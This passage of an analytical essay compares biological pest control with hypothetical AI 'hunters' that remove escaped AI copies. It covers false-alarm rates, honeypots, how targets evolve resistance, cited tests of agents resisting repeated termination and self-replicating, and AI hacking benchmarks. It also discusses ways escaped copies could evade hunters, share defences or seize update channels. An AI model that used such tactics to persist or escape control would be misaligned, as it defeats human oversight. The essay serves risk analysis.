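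Choice tests can mislead in the other direction. *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) discusses a seed beetle, released against broom, that unexpectedly attacked a related tree. Researchers had run only choice tests before the release. But a seed-eater has no choice in the field if it is active when its usual host has no suitable seeds. An AI hunter could face a similar situation once it has removed most of its targets. Tests among plentiful escaped copies would reveal little about how it behaves when nearly everything it inspects is lawful software.

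### The record of attacks on other plants

Two reviews have counted how often control agents released against weeds attacked other plants. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, graded the recorded damage on a five-step scale. The lowest grade, minimal, means that the agent occasionally feeds on a plant but has little success breeding on it. Moderate, the middle grade, is the lowest at which a whole plant population reproduces less, and massive means rapid decline or the loss of a species. The second review, by Hinz and colleagues, also drew on theses, unpublished reports and conversations with researchers, which may be why it found more agents that had attacked other plants.

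| | Suckling and Sforza | Hinz and colleagues (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents released | 512 (to May 2012) | 457 (to 2008) |
| Agents recorded attacking non-target plants | 43 (8.4%) | 60 (13.1%) |
| Agents that harmed, or could harm, whole plant populations | 4 (0.8%) | 2 (0.4%), plus the cactus moth |
| Cases in the same plant family as the target | 77% | 76% |

The cactus moth did its worst damage in a place where nobody had released it. Caribbean governments introduced it in 1957 against native cacti that they regarded as weeds. It later reached Florida, either by itself or on nursery plants, and now threatens one of the rarest cacti in North America.

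This is a good record, but the percentages are probably too low, partly because they count agents that died out after release as harmless. About 36% of the agents released against weeds in New Zealand failed to establish. If the same share failed worldwide, the 43 agents in the first review would be about 13% of those that survived, and the four harmful ones about 1.2%. Many agents have also never had a proper follow-up. In New Zealand, eight of 50 agents (16%) attacked other plants, but researchers had systematically surveyed only 33, which raises the rate to 24%. Both reviews argue that somebody would have noticed serious damage. This seems reasonable for the loss of a plant population in a well-studied country, but less so elsewhere.

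Hinz and colleagues identified 132 distinct cases of attack, of which 62 were unexpected. Researchers had never tested the plant concerned in 58 of those 62 cases, and had tested it and wrongly cleared it in the other four. Most mistakes therefore came from incomplete lists of test plants, and the lists have improved. Before 1960, researchers tested crops or nothing at all, and they did not include many plants native to the release area until about 1990. The share of releases that led to an attack fell from 14.8% in the early period to 5.3% after 1990. The share of agents that attacked other plants fell from 18.2% to 9.9%, though that fall could be due to chance (P = 0.061). Stricter regulators may also have contributed to the improvement.

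### The thistle weevil

In the best-documented failure, researchers had good reason to expect an attack on native thistles but badly underestimated it. In 1968 they released the weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus* in North America against musk thistle and other weedy thistles from abroad. Its larvae develop in the flower heads and destroy the seeds. Earlier fieldwork had shown that in Europe the weevil lived on several groups of thistles, including the genus *Cirsium*, which includes many thistles native to North America. Before the release, the researchers tested only one native species, and only with adult weevils, which showed little interest in it. Ranchers wanted the weed gone, and nobody required tests on native thistles.

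The first observations after the release were reassuring. In Montana in the 1970s, the weevils laid eggs on 98–99% of musk thistles but only 22–41% of the native wavyleaf thistles growing among them. In 1984, two of the scientists involved judged it "unlikely that the native thistles will be adopted as a prime host".

From 1997 onwards, Svata Louda and colleagues reported that the weevil was sharply reducing seed production in Platte thistle, a native species. The plant's density in their study plots then fell steeply, and a native fly that feeds in the same flower heads also appeared to decline. By then the weevil was using about a third of the native *Cirsium* species examined.

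One possible explanation was that the weevil had evolved a preference for native thistles. *Re-test of Rhinocyllus conicus host specificity, and the prediction of ecological risk* (Arnett and Louda, 2002) checked this by repeating the original experiments with weevils from a population that had lived in North America for 28 generations. Each of 32 cages held a branch of musk thistle, a branch of Platte thistle and two pairs of weevils. The weevils laid eggs on the musk thistle in 93% of the cages and on the Platte thistle in 68%. Larvae also grew faster on musk thistle. The weevil's preferences had not changed, so Arnett and Louda concluded that such tests can show whether an insect will accept a plant but not how much it will damage that plant.

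The same lesson came from a later weevil, *Larinus planus*, which had been tested more thoroughly. In a 1990 study that included native thistles, researchers expected only "occasional feeding and oviposition" on them. By 2000, the weevil was destroying more seed on a native thistle in Colorado than on the weed it was meant to control.

The likely reason is that an insect's preference determines what share of its eggs goes to each plant, while the number of eggs also depends on how many insects there are. Weevils that strongly prefer musk thistle can still ruin Platte thistle if there are enough of them. Hinz and colleagues found that agents that became abundant were no more likely to attack other plants (46 of 336 releases) than agents that stayed scarcer (39 of 316). This is compatible with the damage to Platte thistle, because they counted whether an attack happened, and the damage came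 from how heavy the attack was. A hunter's error rate likewise means little unless we know how many hunters there are and how often they inspect each machine.

### What could mark out an escaped AI

Wapshere's method works because relatedness is a good guide to risk. The nearest equivalent for AI is the similarity between two models' weights, but this fails for open-weight models because the closest relative of an escaped copy is an identical file on the computer of somebody who downloaded it lawfully. In a few of the runs that Air and colleagues observed, the agent downloaded the public weights from Hugging Face instead of transferring them from the machine it was on, so nobody could tell from that file whether it belonged to an escaped copy.

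A hunter that looked for an exact match to the escaped AI's weights would miss altered copies, because further training changes the weights, and so does compressing them to fit a smaller machine. A looser match would catch those copies, but it would also catch the many lawful variants that people make in the same ways. A hunter that searched for weights would find none on the weaker devices in Guan and colleagues' experiment, because the worm ran there without its own model.

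Weights are a much better guide if the escaped model is closed. Only the developer and its approved hosts should have a copy, so a match anywhere else would be strong evidence of theft. The developer would first have to give the hunter a reliable way to recognise the model. A closed model is probably the most favourable case for a hunter, but the models that have copied themselves in experiments so far were open-weight.

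The hunter could instead look for the software around the model. In Palisade's chain across four countries, each copy passed on the original prompt, which would have been easy to search for, but a copy could reword its prompt and keep working. The harnesses are even less distinctive, because the open-weight models in these tests used standard coding tools. A hunter that removed those tools wherever it found them would mainly disrupt programmers' work.

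The hunter would then have to rely on behaviour. Escaped agents would install models on new machines, move very large files and run for days without supervision, but so do lawful agents that manage servers. Breaking into other computers is stronger evidence, but security companies also do this at their clients' request. A hunter that relied on behaviour would also miss some escaped copies. A stored copy does nothing, and one that supported itself through ordinary online work might look like any other agent doing the same work.

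An escaped agent is hard to tell from a lawful one because the main difference is whether somebody entitled to run it has agreed to do so, and that agreement often leaves no trace on the machine. Unlike an authorised defender, a hunter that enters without the owner's knowledge cannot ask the owner, so it has to guess.

Governments could help hunters recognize lawful agents by giving those agents a signed credential and telling hunters to leave its holders alone. But for years, many lawful agents would have no credential, particularly home-made ones and those from countries outside the scheme. An escaped copy on a stolen machine might also be able to use the credential of a lawful agent already there.

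### Honeypots

Defenders would know better what to look for if they had watched real escaped agents. *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots*, a forum post from when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was new, proposes luring them into *honeypots*, decoy systems whose operators record what every visitor does. The post recommends decoys that would be valuable to a recently escaped agent but of little use to businesses or ordinary people, such as cloud servers for rent without an identity check and large groups of poorly protected household devices.

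The post also suggests building decoys that range from crude to well hidden. If agents entered only the crudest ones, defenders could infer that escaped AI was still unsophisticated. Visits to the best-hidden ones would be a serious warning. It says operators should start early, while there are few such agents, so that they know what normal traffic looks like. They might also keep a captured agent running in a simulation instead of removing it. The post reports no captures, so it offers no evidence that any of this works.

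The post's author raises the obvious objection that a very capable AI would recognise the traps. One commenter also worried that the post could end up in a rogue AI's training data. The author replied that the plan is aimed at early, weaker agents, which might waste resources on being cautious. This is a fair answer as far as warning goes, but it creates a problem for specificity, because defenders would learn to recognise careless agents and might then miss the careful ones.

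A second problem is that human criminals also want servers that nobody can trace to them. Honeypots that offer such servers would attract many criminals and the ordinary software they use, and somebody would have to sort the escaped agents from the rest. Honeypots also provide few examples of lawful agents at work. They can help a hunter's designers raise its detection rate, but the designers need a large and varied sample of lawful software to measure how often the hunter would attack such software.

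Honeypots may be more useful to authorised defenders than to hunters. If an agent breaks into a decoy, its operator will have to explain why, whatever model the agent runs on. The honeypot's owner can record the address the intrusion came from and pass it to a provider or the police without entering anyone else's machine.

### When the targets become rare

Rare targets led to many false alarms in the example of DARPA's botnet detector, and the problem grows as targets become rarer. Suppose there are 10,000 escaped copies and 10 million lawful agents. A hunter recognises 99.9% of escaped copies and mistakes 0.1% of lawful agents for escaped ones. It removes 9,990 escaped copies and 10,000 lawful agents, so about half of its removals are wrong.

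In general, let E be the number of escaped copies, L the number of lawful agents, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of removals that are wrong is then:

fL / (dE + fL)

If the false-alarm rate were one in a million, the hunter's first sweep would remove 9,990 escaped copies and only ten lawful agents, leaving ten escaped copies running. The second sweep would remove about ten escaped copies and another ten lawful agents, so about half of its removals would be wrong.

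| Escaped copies | False-alarm rate | Correct removals | Wrong removals | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9,990 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9,990 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Each time the escaped population falls to a tenth of its size, the hunter's false-alarm rate must also fall to a tenth to keep the share of mistakes among its detections the same. A hunter therefore needs higher specificity as it succeeds. The same hunter could be accurate enough at the height of an outbreak and do mostly harm by the end.

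A hunter's designers would struggle to show that it was accurate enough for the final stage. To be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was no higher than one in a million, they would need to run it on about three million different lawful agents without a false alarm.

The number of hunters also matters, as the number of weevils did. If 1,000 hunters each inspected every lawful agent once, and their mistakes were independent, a false-alarm rate of one in a million per inspection would give each agent about a one in 1,000 chance of being wrongly flagged. The hunters could share a list of agents they had already cleared, but an escaped copy would then have a strong reason to get onto it.

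Correlated mistakes would be worse than independent ones. Lawful agents come in large batches of nearly identical software, so a hunter that misjudged one popular product might remove every copy, including those in hospitals or banks. This could happen even if the hunter averaged only one mistake in a million, because the mistakes could come 100,000 at a time.

### A rule for when to stop

Insects that can live on only one weed may damage other plants nearby when the weed becomes scarce, but the damage lasts only days or weeks if they cannot breed on those plants. A hunter doesn't feed on escaped AI and could go on inspecting lawful software indefinitely, so somebody has to decide in advance when it should stop.

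The decision depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let B be the harm prevented by removing one escaped copy, including the harm that its later copies would have done. Let C be the harm caused by removing one lawful agent. Another sweep is worthwhile only if the first total exceeds the second:

dEB > fLC

Hunting should therefore stop when the number of escaped copies falls to:

E = fLC / dB

If one escaped copy is as harmful as the loss of one lawful agent, hunters with a false-alarm rate of one in a million should stop when about ten copies remain. Hunters with a rate of one in 1,000 should stop at 10,010 copies, so in the example above they should not have started. If one escaped copy is 1,000 times as harmful as the loss of one lawful agent, these less accurate hunters could continue until about ten copies remained.

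With the better hunter and the same 1,000-fold difference, the threshold falls to one hundredth of a copy, so another sweep is worthwhile if the chance that one last copy survives is more than about 1 in 100. In the kind of emergency Vermeer describes, B could be so large that the rule would justify hunting almost regardless of the harm to lawful software. A government that used the rule would need to estimate B before the crisis, because officials who had already released hunters would be tempted to choose a figure that kept the hunters running.

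Nobody would know E directly, but the hunters' results would give some indication of it. With a false-alarm rate of one in a million, they would flag about 10,000 agents on the first sweep, 20 on the second, and ten on each sweep after that. Once the number stopped falling, most of the flagged agents would probably be lawful, though a few escaped copies might instead be multiplying as fast as the hunters removed them. Investigators could tell which was happening by examining a sample of the flagged agents. Steady visits to honeypots would also point to surviving copies.

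The rule also assumes that the hunter removes everything it flags. It could instead report the software and leave the machine alone. Checking the 20,000 reports from the weaker hunter's first sweep by hand would be slow, and the copies would keep spreading in the meantime. Checking 20 reports would take a small team a few days, and the team could start by asking the owners. The case for letting a hunter remove software on its own is therefore strongest when there are many escaped copies, and it may disappear well before the last copy is removed.

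## How targets adapt to the enemies sent against them

The stopping rule assumes that a hunter recognises escaped copies as reliably on its tenth sweep as on its first. But the copies that survive a sweep may be the hardest to recognise, and may have worked out what happened to the others. Insects have often become resistant to chemical pesticides but seem to become resistant to living control agents much less often. McGowan and Boulton (2025), in *Is resistance futile?*, know of only a handful of reported cases. Two of the best-documented failures of biological control show how resistance can develop.

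### The stem weevil and its wasp

The Argentine stem weevil is a small beetle whose larvae tunnel through the stems of pasture grasses, where insecticides barely reach them. By the 1980s it cost New Zealand's farmers between NZ$74 million and NZ$251 million a year. In 1991 researchers introduced *Microctonus hyperodae*, a parasitoid wasp from the weevil's native range. Parasitoids are insects that lay their eggs in or on other insects, which the young then kill. At its peak in the early years, the wasp parasitised 80–90% of the weevils.

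*Intensified agriculture favors evolved resistance to biological control* (Tomasetto, Tylianakis and colleagues, 2017) uses 21 years of records on weevils and the parasitic wasp released to control them. The records cover 196 sites and are based on dissections of about 11,000 weevils. The paper uses only winter samples, because neither insect is active then and parasitism rates hold steady. Parasitism had fallen by 44%. At each location the fall began about seven years, or 14 weevil generations, after the wasp's release and levelled off after about 12 years. The weevil was again causing about NZ$160 million in damage a year.

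The timing is the best evidence that the weevils had adapted. Researchers had released the wasp in different regions between 1991 and 1998. Measured from each region's release date, the decline was the same even in very different climates. Rainfall, warmth, altitude and the number of wasps released did not explain it. The decline also did not start in one place and spread, as it would have if a single new mutation were responsible. Tomasetto and colleagues think it more likely that a few resistant weevils already lived everywhere and became common as the others died, though they had not tested this genetically.

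How the weevils resist is less clear, but a change in behaviour seems more likely than an immune defence. *Severe Insect Pest Impacts on New Zealand Pasture* describes experiments in which weevils were more evasive in 2018 than in 1993. Many insects kill a parasitoid's egg by surrounding it with blood cells (encapsulation), but nobody has seen this in thousands of dissected stem weevils. The type of grass also matters. In laboratory cages, wasps parasitised about 46% of weevils on perennial ryegrass, the main grass of intensive pasture, and about 75% on a less common ryegrass. Unpublished tests from the 1990s had found no difference between the two grasses, so the weevils may have adapted mainly to the conditions in which most of them live.

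Several features of the New Zealand case probably favoured the weevil. It reproduces sexually, which mixes its genes in every generation, whereas the wasps descend from only 132 founders and are females that produce near-copies of themselves. The pasture is also uniform, with few refuges from the wasps and few other predators to complicate the weevil's evolution. *Asymmetry in reproduction strategies drives evolution of resistance in biological control systems* models the difference in reproduction by giving the wasp no genetic variation. The evolutionary part of the model lacks field data, so the model supports this explanation but does not confirm it.

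Goldson, Tomasetto and Popay (2014) had already warned that a very effective control agent could cause its own failure under these conditions. The more weevils it kills, the greater the advantage of any weevil that can avoid it.

### The larch sawfly

The larch sawfly, whose larvae strip larch trees of their needles, became resistant to a parasitoid wasp even though its females reproduce without mating and males are rare (Natural Resources Canada, *Larch sawfly*). Foresters brought the wasp from England to Canada between 1910 and 1913, according to Muldrew's *The Biological Control Program Against the Larch Sawfly* (1965). The wasp was highly successful until about 1940, when sawflies in Manitoba began to survive by encapsulating its eggs. Coppel and Leius, in *History of the Larch Sawfly, with Notes on Origin and Biology*, report that sawflies in Manitoba and Saskatchewan later encapsulated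 nearly all the wasp's eggs, while those in British Columbia rarely encapsulated more than 4%.

The foresters may have imported the resistance. They released the wasps by setting out English sawfly cocoons, and some of the cocoons contained healthy sawflies. Muldrew thinks these sawflies may have belonged to a resistant strain, which then spread across the country, though he also considers a new mutation possible.

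Canada regained control of the sawfly by introducing different parasitoids. In the late 1950s, foresters released wasps of the same species from Bavaria, which were better at surviving encapsulation. In the 1960s they added a second species, which is now the main parasitoid controlling the sawfly. Nearly 20 years passed between the first signs of resistance and the release of the Bavarian wasps.

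### Why resistance is usually rare

Holt and Hochberg (1997), in *When Is Biological-Control Evolutionarily Stable (Or Is It)*, suggest several reasons why such failures are uncommon. The pest may lack suitable genetic variation, or its genes may limit how it can change. Selection for resistance may be weak or vary over time, and the enemy may evolve too. Holt and Hochberg concentrate on weak selection, because it seems odd that an enemy could hold down a pest's numbers without strongly favoring resistant pests. They argue that pests often have refuges, places the enemy rarely reaches, where resistance brings no benefit.

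Suppose a wasp kills 90% of ordinary pests and 40% of resistant ones, and young pests inherit their parent's type. Resistant pests survive six times as often (60% against 10%). If they start as 1 in 10,000, they will be half the population after about five generations. Now suppose half the pests of each type live in a refuge the wasp can't reach. Survival rises to 55% for ordinary pests and 80% for resistant ones, so resistant pests survive only 1.45 times as often, and the same change takes about 25 generations. The wasp still kills 45% of ordinary pests each generation.

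Resistance may also make pests reproduce less. If resistant pests have a third fewer offspring, their advantage in the example with a refuge falls to 0.97, and resistance dies out. Without the refuge, the same reduction would only lower the advantage from six times to four, and resistance would still spread quickly.

McGowan and Boulton found that glasshouse whiteflies that survived an attack by a parasitoid wasp had far fewer young. About 30% of the young whiteflies they exposed to the wasp survived, compared with 97% of those they did not expose. Survival ranged from none to about 60% between families, and part of the difference appeared to be heritable. The whiteflies that survived an attack laid about 21 eggs in four days, against 37 for unexposed whiteflies, and 16% of their eggs hatched, against 28%, so they had about a third as many young. McGowan and Boulton could not measure how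 much resistance harms a whitefly that no wasp attacks.

### Whether the same protections apply to AI

A refuge would probably help an escaped AI adapt. A copy on a machine that hunters cannot enter could study reports from copies under attack, work out a defence and send it to them, whereas an insect in a refuge learns nothing about the wasps outside. If hunters had orders to avoid hospitals, for example, the AI could use hospital computers to prepare defences as well as to hide.

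The drawbacks of hiding are a better protection. A copy that hides may have to run slowly, move fewer files and attack fewer machines. Unlike an insect with a gene that protects it but slows its breeding, the copy can drop its defence once the hunters have gone, so these drawbacks would not prevent the defence from spreading. But they could slow the population's growth. In the clearing equation, the number of copies shrinks when κh exceeds βS. Hiding lowers β, but it also lowers κ because hidden copies are harder to find, so the hunters gain only if hiding slows the copies' spread more than it slows the search.

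Copies of one model can adapt even though they all have the same weights, because those weights can produce many different plans, and an agent can try another if one fails. A weakness in the weights would last longer. If every copy tended to fall for the same deception, a copy could not fix this by choosing a different plan. It would have to notice the weakness and guard against it, retrain itself, or switch to another model. Such a weakness may be the best target for a hunter, though the hunter's designers would have to find it first.

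*Genetic Diversity in Invasive Populations of Argentine Stem Weevil* notes that established control agents keep working partly because they too can evolve in response to the pest. An AI hunter that never changes would be in the same position as the New Zealand wasp, though letting it change brings other risks.

### Adaptation within one lifetime

An escaped AI could probably adapt even faster than the New Zealand weevils, which needed 14 generations over seven years. An AI population could double 14 times in about 12 hours at the faster copying rate estimated from Palisade's simulator, or in just over five days at the slower rate. But an AI would not have to wait for its population to double, because a copy that survives an attack can change its own behaviour immediately.

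Copies of an AI system can also share what they learn. A copy that escaped a hunter could send a description of it to every other copy in seconds, which might protect the whole population. A resistant insect passes its resistance only to its descendants, so the resistance spreads no faster than the insects do. Muldrew estimates that the larch sawfly can spread 60 to 70 miles a year through forest.

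This kind of learning has limits that natural selection doesn't. A copy can only report an attack it notices, so the rest might learn very little from a hunter that removes copies without warning. Copies also need a way to communicate, which defenders could monitor or use to spread false reports. Natural selection works even if no insect understands why the others died. It would also affect an AI population, since copies that happened to be where the hunter didn't look would survive and multiply. An escaped population could therefore keep adapting even if defenders blocked its communication.

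### How malicious software keeps rivals out

Ordinary malicious software already defends captured machines. Attackers routinely close the flaw they came in through, and Weaver and Ellis point out that some worms have kept others out without any extra work by their creators. Slammer and Witty, for example, tied up the vulnerable program as they infected it, so no other worm could get in the same way. Attackers can also patch a machine faster than its administrator can, because they may not care whether the patch breaks something else, which an administrator has to check.

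Rival botnets have competed for the same household devices by shutting each other out. After infecting a device, Mirai stopped any competing malware it found and shut down the remote-login services it had used to get in. Hajime, which appeared in the same period, blocked connections that Mirai used to spread. The first botnet to infect a device had a defensive advantage, but neither normally survived a restart, which could leave the device open to infection again.

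Programmers wrote these defences in advance. The defences show that a hunter would often be unable to get in, but they give little evidence of whether an AI agent would invent its own response if something kept shutting it down.

### Agents under repeated termination

Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory tested something close to this in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They ran agents based on 21 versions of language models as services on a cluster, a group of computers managed together. Each agent had instructions to keep its service continuously available, while an automatic process repeatedly reduced the number of running instances, supposedly to free up resources.

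Most agents noticed that a process was removing their instances and tried to counter it. The obvious response was to start more, but the process kept removing them. To succeed, an agent had to set up a separate deployment that the process did not target, and only seven of the 21 versions completed this move.

| Model | Runs that started a new instance | Runs that moved to a separate deployment | Runs that started more than three instances |
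|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 20% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Several agents repeated a tactic that had already failed. One based on Qwen-2.5-72B kept raising its deployment to nine instances, and the number fell again each time. Others moved successfully but did not detect that they had finished, and started further deployments. A simple remover might therefore defeat many agents like these, although some would use a lot of computing power in the process.

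The agents were following an instruction to keep the service running, so the test measures their ability to adapt rather than any desire to survive. They also had permission to create new deployments, so they did not need to break into anything. A hunter would have looked for the new deployment, but the process that removed their instances never did. All the rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten runs per model, so small differences mean little.

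A more important limitation is the age of the tested models, which all date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Newer models might do much better, as they did in Palisade's replication tests. In many runs, the best of the tested models already recognised that they had to leave the place under attack, and a hunter's designers should expect at least that from a target.

The adaptive worm that Guan and colleagues built shows how software around a model can make it more persistent. Small models often repeat an attack that has already failed, or lose track of a password before they need it. To compensate, Guan and colleagues gave the worm a separate memory for its discoveries and supplied technical guidance when it was relevant. The worm could then return to a difficult machine with some record of what it had tried.

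Despite the worm's persistence, an average of 12.6 of the 33 machines on the deliberately weakened network still had no copy of it at the end. This is encouraging for owners who want to keep an escaped AI out, but less so for anyone relying on a hunter. A hunter with similar skills would presumably fail on some machines too, and it would most need to enter the ones the AI had already repaired.

### Fixed hunters and hunters that rewrite themselves

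If a hunter stays exactly as its designers tested it, the escaped AI can learn its methods, and the hunter will gradually stop working. If it rewrites itself to keep up, as Vermeer wanted digital vermin to do, the earlier tests no longer apply to the program that is running. In principle, the designers would have to repeat the test on about three million lawful agents after each rewrite that could affect the hunter's judgement.

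Liu and colleagues studied agents that changed with experience by storing memories and making tools for later use. The agents often adopted shortcuts that improved their measured results at other people's expense. In tests of whether agents would reuse unsafe tools they had made, ten models did so 43% of the time on average. A written safety reminder lowered the average to only 35%, and one model did worse with the reminder.

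Self-modification did not always make agents less safe. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite the file of their own basic instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried 30 attacks that used hidden or deceptive instructions. The attacks' success rate fell by 3 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers attribute this to the unusual amount of security discussion on the site.

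The two results are compatible if the effect of self-modification depends on what an agent learns from. A hunter would learn mainly from fighting an opponent that has every reason to mislead it. For example, an escaped AI could copy some of its distinctive features into lawful software, so that a hunter that updated its idea of the target would start attacking the wrong programs.

Designers might let the part of the hunter that plans a way into a machine adapt freely, while a fixed, tested recogniser decides what to remove. This would be much safer for lawful software, because a fixed recogniser that falls behind mostly misses escaped copies and does not start flagging new kinds of lawful program. The hunter could still become ineffective, since the escaped AI would only need to change whatever the recogniser looks for. The adaptive part could also do damage on its way in, even if the hunter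 never removed the wrong program.

### Replacing hunters often

Another reply is that no single hunter needs to adapt. Engineers could release many cheap, fixed hunters and frequently replace them with new versions, testing each version before release. Anti-virus companies already update their products in roughly this way, and the Bavarian wasps show that changing the enemy can restore control of a resistant pest.

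The replacements would have to arrive quickly. Suppose each version removes 90% of the copies before the rest learn to avoid it. The survivors would need 3.3 doublings to restore their numbers, which would take about three hours at the faster copying rate and 30 hours at the slower one. If each version removed 99%, recovery would take about six hours or two and a half days. In that time the engineers would have to capture an adapted copy, find a new weakness, and build and test the next version. This seems unrealistic at the faster rate, but at the slower rate it might be possible for small changes if the engineers already had a large collection of lawful software for testing.

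Biologists have needed much longer to deploy an effective enemy. *Using Genomic Data to Infer Evolutionary Processes in the Asexual Parasitoid* describes a related wasp whose strain already in New Zealand did not work against another weevil, first detected in 1996. Researchers found an Irish strain that did, but released it only in 2006, after extensive evaluation in quarantine. Software is faster to build and test than a wasp, but unlike the weevil, an AI target could change every few hours.

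A government could save time by preparing several different hunters before an escape. If it released four together, and each had an independent 90% chance of catching any given copy, about 1 copy in 10,000 would evade them all. Tomasetto and colleagues similarly explain that pests seldom become resistant where they have several kinds of enemy, because a trait that helps against one may not help against another. But the hunters' chances would probably not be independent, because a copy that hid well from one would often hide well from the rest. If each of the four were as accurate as a single hunter but made different mistakes, together they would also mistake lawful software for escaped copies roughly four times as often.

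Hunters prepared in advance might also be too weak. McGowan and Boulton warn that companies usually rear parasitoid wasps on insects that are easy to parasitise, so the wasps can lose their ability to overcome resistant ones. Engineers could make the same mistake if they developed hunters against laboratory copies of the escaped AI that did not resist. To keep the hunters effective, they would need recent examples of the escaped AI, perhaps from honeypots.

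Frequent replacement is also much easier for an authorised defender than for a hunter that breaks in. The defender's operator can send it a new version whenever one is ready. A hunter has to close the way in, or the escaped AI will return, but this can also shut out the next hunter. The old version could keep a channel open for updates, but the escaped AI would then have a strong reason to capture that channel, because controlling it could let the AI take over every hunter at once.

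## Whether a hunter stays on task and stops when the work is done

The channel that delivers new versions to a hunter could also deliver an order to stop. Biologists can't send such an order to a control agent that is already established. The American campaign against a shrub called tamarisk shows what happens when a government changes its mind that late.

### The tamarisk beetle

Tamarisk, or saltcedar, comes from Eurasia and North Africa and reached the United States in the late 19th century. Stahlke, Bitume and colleagues (2021) report in *Hybridization and range expansion in tamarisk beetles* that it covers at least 360,000 hectares, mainly along western rivers, and that clearing it by ordinary means can cost millions of dollars per project. The US Department of Agriculture began research on biological control in 1986 and chose *Diorhabda*, a group of small leaf beetles that strip tamarisk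 of its leaves.

By then some native animals were using the shrub, including the southwestern willow flycatcher, a small migratory bird that nests in it. According to court papers in *Center for Biological Diversity et al v. Vilsack et al*, the department scheduled the first release for June 1995 but delayed it after the US Fish and Wildlife Service listed the bird as endangered. The beetles were released in 2001. In 2005 the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the agency that issues release permits, began its own programme in the northern states. According to APHIS's *Availability of an Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (2019), the programme used only a few locations, all outside the flycatcher's habitat.

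The beetle's seasonal timing seemed likely to keep it north of the 38th parallel, roughly the latitude of San Francisco. *Diorhabda* stops breeding and goes dormant when days fall below a certain length. Summer days are shorter in the south, so beetles from China and Kazakhstan went dormant there while the tamarisk was still growing. In *Seasonal Timing of Diapause Induction Limits the Effective Range of Diorhabda elongata*, Bean, Dudley and Keller (2007) predicted that this early dormancy would kill many beetles south of the parallel. They thought it could explain why the beetle had failed to establish there.

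This limit did not last. Bean, Dalin and Dudley (2012), in *Evolution of critical day length for diapause induction enables range expansion*, sampled beetles from four sites seven years after their introduction and measured the day length at which half of them went dormant. That day length had become shorter, by an amount that varied with latitude. At one site, the change was accompanied by 16 extra days of breeding, which brought the beetle's seasonal timing closer to the shrub's.

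People also helped the beetles spread south. Researchers introduced four more populations, from places such as Crete and Tunisia, mainly in western Texas where the original beetles had failed. APHIS reports that the beetles spread more on their own than it had expected, and that people deliberately carried them into the flycatcher's habitat. The beetles defoliated the trees there, which made it harder for the birds to nest successfully.

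In June 2010, APHIS ended its programme in 13 states and cancelled every permit to release the beetles or move them between states, according to a memo to officials (Dowdy 2010, *USDA APHIS PPQ Moratorium for Biological Control of Saltcedar*). Researchers could not release the beetles they already had in field cages. Anyone who moved the beetles without permission risked a fine of up to $250,000. High Country News describes an ecologist dismantling part of a project that had run for more than a decade, because the suspension covered his research permits too.

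None of this affected the beetles already in the wild. In *Evolution of reproductive life‐history and dispersal traits during the range expansion*, Clark, Bitume and colleagues (2022) mapped the edge of the beetle's range each year from 2010 to 2016, as it spread south along the rivers. They also raised beetles from the edge and from the original release sites under the same laboratory conditions. The beetles from the edge had become faster breeders, with heavier females that laid more eggs and started laying sooner. They were not clearly better fliers, since the males flew more only in some circumstances, mainly when they had not mated and had grown up at low density.

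APHIS had few ways left to influence the beetles. It urged landowners not to move any more of them. *Field demonstration of a semiochemical treatment that enhances Diorhabda carinulata biological control* describes a scented lure, but the lure gathers beetles on chosen plants to increase the damage they do there, and it could not clear them from a river system. In 2016 a court found that APHIS had failed to meet a legal duty to help conserve the flycatcher. The agency completed its assessment of possible conservation measures in late 2019, more than nine years after it cancelled the permits.

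The beetle did harm because an endangered bird had come to use its target plant along some rivers. The beetle had not switched to a new plant, and Stahlke and colleagues know of no documented case in which a control agent evolved a wider fundamental host range. An AI hunter that attacked only escaped copies could do harm in a similar way. Copies that supported themselves through ordinary online work would have customers, some of whom might rely on them without knowing what they were. A hunter that removed every copy overnight would cut those customers off.

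The trait that evolved determined when the beetle stopped breeding. In the south, beetles that stopped a little later presumably left more offspring, and the limit that had kept the species in the north grew weaker. If hunters vary in when they stop, those that stop late will likewise make more copies of themselves than those that stop on time.

### Offensive skill and the limits of a task

A beetle's biology keeps its diet narrow, but an AI hunter would have to follow its instructions to stay on target. The closest evidence on whether it would comes from general-purpose AI agents with hacking skills and a goal.

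Vermeer's first requirement for a hunter, offensive skill, now looks much easier to meet than when he wrote in 2025. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had hardened, with no attack route planted in it. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in and reached their goal in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The agents received only an objective and had to devise their own techniques. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

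AISI gave several caveats for this result. Nobody was defending the network, some Windows protections were off, and a configuration mistake let the agents reach protected services more directly than AISI had intended. An escaped AI could defend itself much more actively. The configuration mistake is also relevant because a hunter would need to exploit openings that nobody had foreseen, and the same ability would help it get around a carelessly written limit.

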